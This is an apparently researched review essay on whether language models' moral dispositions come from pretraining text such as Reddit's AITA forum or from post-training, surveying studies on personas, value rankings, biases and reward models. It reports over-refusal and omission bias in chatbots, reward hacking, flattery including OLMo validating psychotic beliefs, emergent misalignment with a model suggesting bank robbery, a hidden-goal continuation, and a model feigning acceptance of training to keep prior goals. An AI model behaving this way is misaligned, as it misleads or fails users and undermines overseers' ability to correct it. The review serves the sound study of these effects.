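The strongest evidence that training can select a character is emergent misalignment, a side effect in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with about 6,000 examples per subject. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

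On the persona theory, someone who gives dangerous advice about brakes is probably careless or malicious in other ways too, so a model trained on the advice learns the whole character. Training on the same insecure code no longer makes a model broadly malicious if the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. This result supports the theory particularly well, because writing insecure code on request is little evidence of the writer's character.

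Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, each tending to be active on a recognisable kind of text. Ten of the 2.1 million features most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Turning up the strongest, which they named "toxic persona", made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the damaged models behave better. The other nine are mostly about sarcasm, fiction and scathing reviews, which are as much ways of writing as characters.

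To interpret the toxic persona feature, the team searched web text for the passages that activated it most. These were mainly quotations from morally questionable people. One reports that airmen were overheard joking about the buildings they had fired on in the war, and another is about an award for sexist remarks.

The search shows which pages activate the feature in the finished model. It doesn't show that GPT-4o learned cruelty from such pages, or that the feature would be weaker had the model been trained without them, because a feature can be active even on a page the model has never seen.

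Wang and colleagues searched WebText, the GPT-2 training corpus of pages linked from Reddit, rather than the data they used to train the autoencoder. WebText leaves out the Reddit discussions themselves, so the search could hardly have found an AITA thread, even if such threads were the feature's main source.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar search on a million web pages from Dolma 3, using 23 features from four open models. The highest-ranking pages were mostly blogs and opinion posts on political or morally loaded subjects, along with fan-site descriptions of fictional characters. These pages are closer to informal moral debate, although a blog post can be a monologue. The four models' pretraining data is secret, so Dolma 3 is only a stand-in for it. The team also sampled equally from 24 topics, which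 gives rare topics more weight than they have in real training.

They then fine-tuned models on pages that the search had found. These are results for Gemma 3 27B:

| Fine-tuning data (1,000 examples) | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| The human-written pages, tidied up | 4.6 |
| New questions and answers that a model wrote from those pages | 10.4 |
| New questions and answers that a model wrote from random pages | 4.0 |

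The human-written pages also made 32 percent of the model's answers incoherent, so even the 4.6 percent is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written answers barely activated the toxic persona feature, even when the answers were wrong. Their data was code, mathematics and general questions, not moral debate.

Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that text written as an assistant's answers does this efficiently. Similarly, in a study of good conduct, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, Minder and colleagues found that moral reflections made little difference to a base model's answers about the constitution (52.1 percent correct against 49.3) until post-training. On this view, a model could learn a persona from forum pages in pretraining even if fine-tuning on those pages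 is a poor way to bring it out. Testing that would mean adding or removing the pages in pretraining, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do.

### Other models for the assistant

If post-training does select a character, it needn't be a forum debater. Advice columnists, professionals and fictional robots are also in the training text.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles. They measured how closely each model's internal activity in a role resembled its activity when it answered normally, as the default assistant. "Generalist" was among the closest roles in all three models. Llama's default was also close to "teacher" and "reviewer", and far from "fool", "zealot" and "narcissist". In a similar comparison with traits, Llama's default was close to "patient" and "diplomatic" and far from "petty", "sarcastic"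 and "flippant".

The Assistant Axis is the direction in a model's activations from the average role to the default assistant. Steering base models along it mainly produced helpful human personas, such as consultants and coaches. This suggests that the assistant persona is more likely to draw on professionals than on the harsher AITA commenters.

But as with verdicts, resemblance doesn't establish origin. Many forum members are patient, and a model may have learned how a patient adviser talks partly from them. The closest and most distant roles don't include a forum commenter or an advice columnist, so the study doesn't compare those two. The evidence that the same structure exists before post-training is also a little weaker than it seems, because for Gemma's base model the researchers reused text that the post-trained version had written, which could make the two look more alike.

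Fictional AIs have also influenced the assistant. When Anthropic's researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this. The experiment by Tice and colleagues also suggests that an assistant's conduct depends partly on the text about AI in its training data. Stories about AI rarely cover everyday moral questions, such as whether a guest may skip a wedding, so for these the assistant presumably has to draw on human speakers of some kind. Lu and colleagues think it is an amalgam of many such speakers.

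Models can also drift out of the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users often pushed models away from their default. People who ask a chatbot about a family quarrel may well be upset, so a forum speaker could be most likely to reappear in those conversations, though nobody has shown that this happens. When the researchers pushed models far from the default, the models' writing often became mystical and theatrical, which is not how people write on AITA.

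### Forum manner and forum norms

Kumar and colleagues tested directly whether assistants write advice the way forum members do. They took 1,280 situations from Reddit, including AITA posts grouped by verdict, and compared the replies each community had upvoted with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models saw the situation but not the name of the subreddit. About 46 percent of the human replies were of the Healer type, while 91 to almost 100 percent of the models' replies were. The size of the gap depended on which model classified the replies, but the assistants' replies always varied less than people's.

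In OLMo 3, this uniformity appears mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The share of Healer replies rose from 26.9 percent in the base model to 70.2 percent after that stage, and reached 74.0 percent in the final model. If the base model can write like a forum debater, post-training mostly favors other styles.

An assistant could drop the manner of forum speakers and keep their norms. A Healer reply can gently tell the babysitter that she owes her sister the truth, and a Stoic reply would make the same judgement more bluntly. Kumar and colleagues measured each reply's approach, not its verdict, so their results can't show whether the assistant keeps the norms.

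The researchers do have evidence on another possibility, that forum text teaches a model what people would say without shaping the character who answers. Before OLMo 3 7B Instruct wrote a reply, they used a simple classifier on its internal activity to predict whether the human reply had called for support, challenge or practical help. They counted harsh replies as calls for constructive challenge. The classifier's accuracy averaged 65.4 percent across the three kinds, while the model's replies matched the kind called for only 30.8 percent of the time. Where challenge was called for, the classifier was correct in 75 percent of cases and the model's replies offered it in 5 percent.

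So the model held information about how people would respond, but its assistant mostly didn't act on it, as we'd expect if forum knowledge belongs to the model as author and not to the assistant as character. However, a classifier that saw only the model's initial representation of the words already reached 59.9 percent, so much of the information was in the post itself. Being able to read the information from the model's representations also doesn't prove that the model uses it.

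Training the assistant on human replies restored the variety. But where the human had challenged the person constructively, 57 to 68 percent of the retrained models' replies were harsh and offered no way forward. In a blinded study, 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked the retrained models above the original assistant only about a quarter of the time. Developers who train on people's preferences therefore have a reason to move away from the forum's style, whatever they think of its ethics.

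### A norm or a range

If the persona theory is right, a model could learn a harsh speaker and a forgiving one separately from AITA replies, each fairly consistent, so opposing replies may cancel out less than in a simple average.

CTRL offers a glimpse of how this works. Because every training text carried a source label, Keskar and colleagues could estimate which source a sentence most resembled:

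P(source | sentence) ∝ P(sentence | source) × P(source)

Every source started with the same probability, P(source), so that large sources wouldn't automatically rank highest. The subreddit r/science was among the top three sources for both "Global warming is a lie." and "Global warming is a real phenomenon." Contradictory claims often had the same likely sources, since people who disagree tend to argue in the same place. Removing a full stop could change the rankings.

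A forum's name therefore identifies a set of speakers and a subject more reliably than it identifies a position. When the speakers disagree, something else, such as post-training or the wording of the prompt, has to determine which view the model expresses. The choice of speaker matters little on a question where nearly everyone agrees. In the invented example, all three speakers would condemn the theft, so that norm would survive almost any selection among them. It would also be the hardest norm to attribute to forums, because nearly everyone holds it.

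### One question in several settings

If models store the habits of different sources separately, a source label should change their behaviour. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web domain in front of its text for the first 90 percent of pretraining, then removed these labels. They could then steer their main model, which had 1.6 billion weights, by putting a domain in front of a prompt. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7 percent with no label, 53.6 percent with 4chan's label and 60.9 percent with a trivia site's. Wikipedia's label made its writing less toxic. The same label also reduced toxicity in a model trained without labels, though by less, so ordinary pretraining already teaches some of these associations.

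*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up pretraining, while labels for topic, format or quality made no noticeable difference. An address apparently contains useful information that those broad categories lack. Neither study included moral questions.

This evidence helps the forum argument by supporting the idea that a model learns forum speakers as a distinct group. But if the model ties their habits to signs of a forum, those habits may not appear when an assistant answers in a chat window, which would weaken the argument.

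There seems to be no published test that puts the same moral question to a base model once as a forum thread and once as a philosophy article. This is roughly what one might find for the babysitting case, with all of the text invented:

| Setting | Opening of the document | Plausible continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Forum thread | A post titled "AITA for faking an illness to see a band?", then the first reply | YTA. She was relying on you, and you lied to her |
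| Philosophy article | Suppose A promises to mind B's children, then feigns illness | A seems to wrong B twice, by breaking the promise and by deceiving her. One might object that the second wrong depends on the first |
| Advice column | A letter from the babysitter, then the columnist's reply | Ring your sister tonight and tell her the truth |

All three treat the lie as something that needs an excuse. The forum reply judges a person, the article separates two wrongs and allows for an objection, and the columnist skips the verdict and says what to do next. An assistant could hold the same norm about lying as all three and respond the way the columnist does.

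Actually running this test would take little compute. Researchers could give a base model several hundred dilemmas in each setting, then check which setting's verdicts best match the finished assistant's answers. They would need dilemmas on which the verdicts differ between settings, and several wordings of each, since the model would continue an article that opens with an objection differently from one that opens with a thesis. A match with the forum setting would show that the assistant resembles the model's forum speakers, though the model might have learned the same verdicts elsewhere.

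The nearest existing evidence comes from assistants. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, for example, found that removing AITA's language from posts changed assistants' verdicts. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an exploratory paper, hypothesizes that a prompt's surface vocabulary, such as medical or legal terms, selects a frame within which the model forms its moral answer. Its measurements don't separate the model's reading of the dilemma from its writing of the answer, so the frame could partly be a product of the answer.

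### How complete the theory is

Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe a spectrum of views about how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the character for its own purposes. They are unsure which view on this spectrum is correct.

The intermediate possibility that matters most for forum debate is that post-training might teach a model to switch between personas, for example to keep each user engaged. Such a model could answer one user as a forgiving friend and another as a stern one. It could draw on forum speakers without consistently following any one speaker's norms, and researchers could not predict its verdicts by studying a single Assistant character.

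Some of Anthropic's own results don't fit the view that a model merely simulates speakers. In one test, a user tosses a coin to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets a harmless probability problem or a request to help poison a city's water. The text stops in the user's turn, just before the result, so the Assistant isn't speaking. The model continued with the result that leads to the harmless task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically split about evenly between the two results. The Assistant's preferences may have affected how the model simulates other speakers, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own.

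Evidence from inside models could also overstate how much of the assistant comes from pretraining, if features kept from pretraining are easier for researchers to interpret than features acquired later. Studies have found some features that exist only after post-training (under 1 percent in one case), often connected with refusals or with questions about the model's emotions.

Anthropic's researchers did not find that the theory became a worse guide to assistants' behaviour as post-training grew during 2025, but they expect more post-training to allow more behaviour that no persona explains. Any influence that forums have through their speakers could then shrink, even if developers removed no threads from the data.

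## What fine-tuning changes and what it inherits

Suppose a base model usually continues the babysitting story with a reply that condemns the lie, while the assistant made from it usually excuses the woman. Fine-tuning changed the verdict, but it could have done so in several ways. It may have overwritten the old verdict, so that nothing in the weights makes it more likely any more. It may have selected a forgiving speaker whom the base model could already simulate, as the persona theory holds. Or it may have suppressed the severity without removing it, so that it could return when conditions change.

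| Process | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Models with different pretraining give the same verdicts after the same fine-tuning, and unrelated training doesn't separate them again | The old differences remain or come back |
| Selecting | The base model already excuses the lie under some prompts, and a few examples make this its usual answer | No prompt or other method gets that answer from the base model |
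| Hiding | The model condemns the lie again after training that has nothing to do with lying | It does so no sooner than a model that never had the disposition |

Most studies compare a model before and after some stage of training. This measures how much the model changed, but usually doesn't identify which of the three processes caused the change.

### Ranking 265 values

The 2026 post *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed OLMo 3 7B Instruct from the base model through every stage of post-training. It used 43,960 questions, each of which poses an implicit choice between two of 265 values. In an invented example, a user asks how to get out of babysitting, and the answer could favour honesty or family harmony.

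For every question, Claude Opus 4 had written 14 sample answers, covering seven degrees of support for each of the two values. Another model compared OLMo's answer with these samples and placed it on a scale from 0 to 6 for each value. The value with the higher position won that match. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a formula of the kind that turns the results of chess games into ratings. Each value i gets a score sᵢ such that:

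P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

If honesty scored 1.0 and family harmony scored 0.2, honesty would win about 69 percent of their matches. The scores are relative, so a model could come to support every value more strongly and keep the same ranking.

OLMo's ranking of values changed most during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instruction examples and during DPO, less during an earlier round of SFT on reasoning examples, and least during reinforcement learning. The instruction examples raised values connected with safety, such as "trauma responsiveness". DPO then lowered these and raised others, such as "goal orientation" and "luxury". The researchers suspect reinforcement learning changed little because its tasks all had checkable answers, although the OLMo 3 report describes also using chat answers graded by another model at this stage.

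Much of this could be a single change, an increase in refusals, counted under many values. For some values, the sample answers showing the strongest support are nearly all refusals. Declining a request can be the top-scoring way to respect "intellectual property rights", for instance. A model that starts refusing more often will therefore score higher on all of these values, even if nothing else has changed. Among 12 leading commercial models, many value rankings correlated strongly with refusal. The refusal-linked values ranked high for Claude models and low for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

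The team wrote a second version of the test to avoid refusals. Changes in the ranking still followed refusal-linked values somewhat, but less closely. In a summary published by MATS, the research programme that hosted the work, the team concludes that most of the change during DPO came from OLMo refusing less often. The study is therefore good evidence that SFT and DPO changed OLMo's answers, but it does little to show that they rearranged hundreds of separate values.

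It is also unclear how well a ranking predicts a model's behaviour. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, which developed the ranking method, found that rankings sometimes predicted behaviour in settings unrelated to safety, but not consistently.

### Which examples caused the change

The same team tried to predict the changes from the training data alone. For DPO, they recorded OLMo's internal activity on the preferred answer in each pair, subtracted its activity on the rejected one, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then measured how far this average pointed towards each value. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short version of the study by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports a correlation of 0.74 between the predicted and actual changes during DPO.

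Predictions from one percent of a dataset were similar to those from the whole, so what the model learned seems to have been spread thinly through the data. The longer post describes the results as somewhat inconclusive. The methods failed on some datasets, and where they succeeded, they may have detected little more than a change in refusals.

The post also shows why finding an influential training example may not explain a behaviour. After DPO, OLMo began to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. An attribution method identified the training pair that most encouraged this, whose preferred answer complied with the user, and the pair that most discouraged it, whose preferred answer refused. Any behaviour has a most influential example, and finding it doesn't explain why the opposing examples had less effect. The same problem applies to forum threads, because a search could easily find one thread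 where commenters condemn a lie and another where they excuse it.

The effect of a training example also depends on the model being trained. In one experiment, researchers trained OLMo on a set of DPO pairs, and separately on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The original labels made OLMo less safe, and the swapped labels made it safer by a larger amount. The researchers conclude that OLMo was easier to push further in the direction SFT had already set than to reverse.

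In the other experiment, a dataset meant to teach harmlessness made OLMo less safe. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but much less safe than what OLMo would have written by itself. A developer who used preference pairs to make a lenient assistant sterner could run into the same problem if the preferred answers were milder than the assistant's own.

Open training data makes stronger tests possible. Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, describes how researchers at the company Goodfire changed individual components of the training pipeline and compared the results with the official checkpoints. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Goodfire also found that the DPO data made the model comply with more harmful requests, even though developers had curated that data.

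### Opinions acquired early in fine-tuning

A second study, *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), used opinions on public questions, which are easier to interpret than a ranking of 265 values. The researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92 percent of them.

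Each model trained on one of two sets of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers. Neither set was designed to teach values, but on the sampled topics, 72 percent of relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 percent of relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers by 38 points, and the model had nearly reached its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The WildChat result is also a kind of inheritance, since the new assistant learned its caution from an older one.

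Bhatia and colleagues say that the preference training which followed caused "minimal to no" drift, but their own figures are less tidy. After training on UltraFeedback, a popular set of preference pairs, the neutral share of answers changed by this many percentage points:

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (a form of reinforcement learning) | −5 | −10 | −18 |
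| DPO | −13 | −12 | −10 |
| SimPO (a relative of DPO) | −10 | −17 | −24 |

The 24-point fall is smaller than WildChat's 38-point fall, but it is not minimal. The safer conclusion is that SFT had the larger effect in these experiments.

The researchers give a convincing reason why preference training often changes opinions less. The preferred and rejected answers in the popular datasets differ mostly in style and length, and take much the same stance. To test this, the researchers had another model, Qwen2.5 72B, write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. DPO on these pairs strongly amplified a stance that SFT had already made common, but moved the model only partway towards one that SFT had made rare. PPO hardly changed the model's stance on immigration, because its objective penalises moving away from the SFT model. Weakening that penalty allowed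 larger shifts.

This may also explain why DPO mattered so much in OLMo 3. Many of its preference pairs combined a large model's answer with a tiny model's, and the two answers could differ in how readily they comply with a request even if they rarely express different opinions.

The speed of the change is consistent with selection, since a base model trained on the web can presumably already write a neutral answer. However, the team never tested whether the old opinions could return, so the result doesn't rule out that they were overwritten or hidden. The team also chose not to study what pretraining contributes. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that instruction-tuning a base model narrows its range of values and shifts the centre of that range. This pattern is also ambiguous, because removing some speakers from a mixture would shift the average of those that remain.

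### Biases that appear in the chatbot

Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested whether GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 are consistent in moral dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the inconsistency with the example of someone who is on an important call while a roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to answer no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

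*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) also found that omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, was stronger in the models than in people. In one experiment, which used everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts, the models still showed strong omission and yes–no biases while the human participants did not, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

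The researchers then compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases. The pretrained version had neither, nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training produced the biases. The comparison also counts against forums as their direct source, since people judging the Reddit dilemmas didn't answer that way. However, study participants may differ from Reddit posters.

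A base model can appear unbiased because it isn't really answering the question. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, the OLMo 2 7B base model picked the same answer option on at least 98.7 percent of the questions in every set, so we can learn almost nothing about its values from its choices before post-training. Llama's base model may have handled the dilemmas better, but when a base model shows no bias, researchers need to check whether it is just repeating one option.

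In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a design that can separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on a model's biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu 2 and Flan, with three random seeds for each of the four combinations. Models that share a dataset should have similar biases if the fine-tuning data determines them, whereas models that share a pretrained base should have similar biases if pretraining does.

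In a study of 32 cognitive biases, including stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group, the pretrained base predicted a model's pattern of biases better than the instruction data did. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same result. Random seeds made some difference, but less than the choice of base.

OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that text. The main runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and could leave more of the base model intact than full fine-tuning would. And most of the biases are errors of reasoning rather than moral leanings.

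Some biases were almost absent before fine-tuning. OLMo's base model scored 0.00 on the certainty effect, an irrational preference for sure outcomes, and its original fine-tuned version scored −0.13. T5's score rose from 0.09 to 0.17. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. If so, Cheung and colleagues could be right that chatbot training made Llama's biases visible, but a different pretrained model given the same training might have developed different ones.

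### Reward models that keep their base model's values

Preference training often relies on a reward model, which scores answers so that the assistant can learn to write ones that score well. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers to score the preferred one higher. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reward model keeps the values of that original language model.

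Researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, some of them had compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

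The difference held across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts. Llama-based models gave relatively more weight to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". When the prompts asked for the best thing, Llama-based models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The effect was medium-sized, and the two groups overlapped in which words they scored highly. Even in the Llama group, an average of 3.7 of the ten highest-scoring tokens were about relationships, compared with 5 in the Gemma group.

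To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training and then persisted. Overcoming most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

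These reward models started from instruction-tuned versions, so they could have inherited the difference from Meta's and Google's post-training. The team checked the purely pretrained versions and found the same difference in the probabilities they gave to the words, so it evidently began before post-training. Still, preferring "Freedom" to "Love" in a one-word answer is very different from judging the babysitter, and the team trained only small models, also with LoRA.

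The theory of reinforcement learning shows why this matters for an assistant. If training fully succeeds, the assistant's new probability for an answer is:

P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × e^(β × reward)

The constant β sets how much the reward counts. A base model's leanings can enter this formula through the old probabilities, and again through the reward if the model that scores the responses has the same leanings.

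### Moral structure before post-training

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looked for moral judgement inside seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. For each of five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), the team ran about 200 short scenarios through each model and found the direction in its internal activity that set those scenarios apart. They then tested these directions on human-labelled Reddit comments from the collection by Trager and colleagues.

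In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the direction separated comments about that foundation from the rest. The distance between the two groups ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so many of the groups overlapped heavily. For each model, the team reported results from the layer that separated the comments best, which somewhat inflates the figures.

Post-training had different effects in different model families. It strengthened the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, but weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. The team also shifted the models' activations along these directions and measured how their answers to a moral questionnaire changed. The instruction-tuned Llama 8B responded more than three times as strongly as its base model, while the instruction-tuned Qwen models responded a quarter to half as strongly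 as theirs. The paper's term for what post-training does, "rewiring", seems fair for these models, because the directions already existed and post-training changed how much they affected the answers.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried to get moral judgements out of base models without giving them any human verdicts. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with random labels on a few cases and keeps revising them. It favours sets of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, and penalises contradictions. For example, if feigning illness to skip work is labelled "wrong", a base model should give "wrong" a higher probability for feigning illness to skip babysitting. Labelling one act wrong and the other fine would therefore usually score worse than labelling both wrong.

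Accuracy rose sharply on everyday moral cases from the ETHICS test, some of which come from AITA:

| Base model | Test | Asked directly (%) | After the search for coherent labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Everyday morality | 65 | 86 |
| Mistral 7B | Everyday morality | 67 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Utilitarian comparisons | 52 | 60 |
| Mistral 7B | Utilitarian comparisons | 49 | 60 |

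On Norm Bank, the method reached at least 81 percent with all four models tested and scored higher than their chatbot versions. The poor ETHICS score of OLMo 3 7B in the attribution study may therefore understate what the model learned, because a model can evidently contain far more information about such cases than its direct answers reveal.

The method recovers knowledge of common verdicts, which is the weakest sense in which a model can have values. It searches for labels that fit together, and the labels that fit best tend to be those most writers share. ETHICS had been public for years before these models came out, so the models may have been trained on some of its cases and answers. Alizadeh and colleagues don't show that a base model would give those verdicts in advice or act on them. But their result makes it unlikely that a model needs human-labelled examples to learn which everyday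 acts people condemn.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (November 2026), Liga, Yu and Magnini tested 14 open models, both base and instruction-tuned, to find out whether they have any machinery specifically for moral judgement. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and had five people check which kind of standard each pair involved: morality, prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence.

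The team had first looked for attention heads that affected a model's moral answers. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. To measure a head's effect, the team copied its output from one phrase of a pair into the other and recorded how much the answer changed. They selected ten heads this way in every model and then tried them on the new pairs.

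These heads mattered just as much for the non-moral judgements. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on non-moral pairs (interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the prompt included the word "morally", and 0.90 times when it didn't. Removing them also reduced the difference the models made between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in ETHICS, which the team hadn't written, by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads.

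The models could still tell the standards apart. They favoured the same standard as the human raters 81 to 92 percent of the time when asked what a phrase was "a matter of". In seven of the eight models tested for this, removing the direction linked to moral words weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by 2 to 11 percent. So moral content has some effect of its own, beyond a general capacity for judging things as better or worse.

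Liga and colleagues found this arrangement both before and after instruction tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning works with a capacity for evaluation inherited from pretraining. But they gave the instruction-tuned models plain text without the chat format, so the result may not fully describe an assistant talking to a user.

### The minority-influence argument

The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, thinks pretraining matters much less to a model's alignment than what comes after it. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written around the time of Claude 4, the group calls pretraining "a minority influence" in response to critics who fear that stories about evil AI will teach models to be evil.

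One group argues that post-training largely shapes a model's dispositions, and its main evidence is how assistants behave. Claude acts like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trains it to be, and very little like a science-fiction robot. It also seems to share Anthropic's concern for animals, although most people who write on the internet care less about them. The group argues that even unwanted traits such as flattery usually come from what post-training rewarded.

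The group expects training on mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers to matter more and more, because success at them may teach a model to pursue success itself. It cites a forecast that this training would grow from 1–10 percent of computing power to half by 2026, but admits that it has no formal argument linking share of computing power to share of a model's values. The studies of fine-tuning suggest that the link is weak. In the Llama model trained on WildChat, most of the shift in opinions on immigration happened within the first tenth of a short fine-tuning run, while reinforcement learning changed OLMo's value ranking less than any other stage did.

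In an Anthropic experiment, a model was trained on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats to get a high reward. The model then cheated more. Every later training method that addressed its behaviour reduced the cheating sharply, though one left a slight, unexplained increase. The documents were more prominent than they would have been in an ordinary pretraining corpus, so the experiment may overstate the usual effect of such text.

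One of readers' two main objections was that a model in a situation unlike anything in post-training might fall back on characters from pretraining. The reader who raised it gave the example of a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, as a false friend in a novel might. Another participant answered that flattery comes from post-training, since people give friendly answers higher ratings, and asked why the model hadn't copied literature's many rude characters instead. The first reader accepted that post-training makes a model flatter people, but suggested that the model learns from pretraining what else a flatterer would do.

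The other objection was that a capable model might pretend to accept its post-training to protect goals it already had. In the discussion, AI Futures Project appears to reply that a model would first have to become capable of pursuing goals, which it expects to happen during later training on tasks, and that this training would mostly replace any goals left from pretraining. It concedes that there could be complications.

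The exchange about flattery is the more relevant of the two to forum debate. Developers may train an assistant to be supportive without specifying what a supportive person thinks about lying to a sister. If the assistant's answer to that comes from pretraining instead, one source could be posts by the forum's forgiving regulars.

Another of the group's arguments doesn't apply to forums as a whole. The group argues that a single new story is "a drop in the ocean" because almost everything ever written shapes a model. That is a good reason not to worry about one essay or one AITA thread, but the millions of exchanges in which people judge each other's conduct together make up part of the writing that shapes a model.

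### How both sets of results can hold

Studies of change and studies of inheritance mostly measure different quantities. The reinforcement learning formula gives a simple illustration. Suppose one base model condemns the babysitter's lie 40 percent of the time and another does so 10 percent of the time. Both then get the same training, which rewards condemning the lie enough to multiply the odds of doing so by about 7.4 (an advantage of 2 in β × reward):

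| Model | Condemns before training (%) | Condemns after training (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 83 | +43 |
| Second | 10 | 45 | +35 |
| Difference between them | 30 | 38 | |

In this example, post-training had a large effect on both models, yet they differed from each other even more afterward than before. Because their post-training was identical, the difference is entirely inherited from pretraining.

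Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and enough supervised fine-tuning can pull different models towards the same answers. Bhatia and colleagues saw something like this when training on WildChat made both Llama and Qwen models mostly neutral on immigration. This is some of the better evidence that fine-tuning can overwrite what models inherit from pretraining. To confirm it, researchers would have to give both models unrelated training afterwards and see whether their answers diverged.

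Results on misbehaviour by AI systems suggest that moral dispositions learned in pretraining might survive fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning moved their post-trained models back towards the rates of misalignment they had before post-training, and OpenAI studied whether such effects outlast the training of a modern reasoning model. Nobody seems to have run similar tests on everyday moral verdicts.

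The two kinds of study also examine different parts of a model. A base model may already encode what people condemn and have internal mechanisms for evaluating conduct, while post-training determines whether the assistant volunteers a judgement, refuses to give one or comforts the user instead. This division fits most of the results on refusals, neutral opinions and moral directions. It fits the reward-model results less well, because the difference those models inherited was in their preferences.

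### Pretraining is not the same as forums

Evidence that a model inherits a disposition from pretraining doesn't show that the disposition came from forum debate. Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, tokenizer and training text, and their developers keep most of that text secret. A larger share of Reddit in one corpus might help explain why one model prefers "Freedom" and the other "Love", but so might a different selection of books or a filter that favours textbooks.

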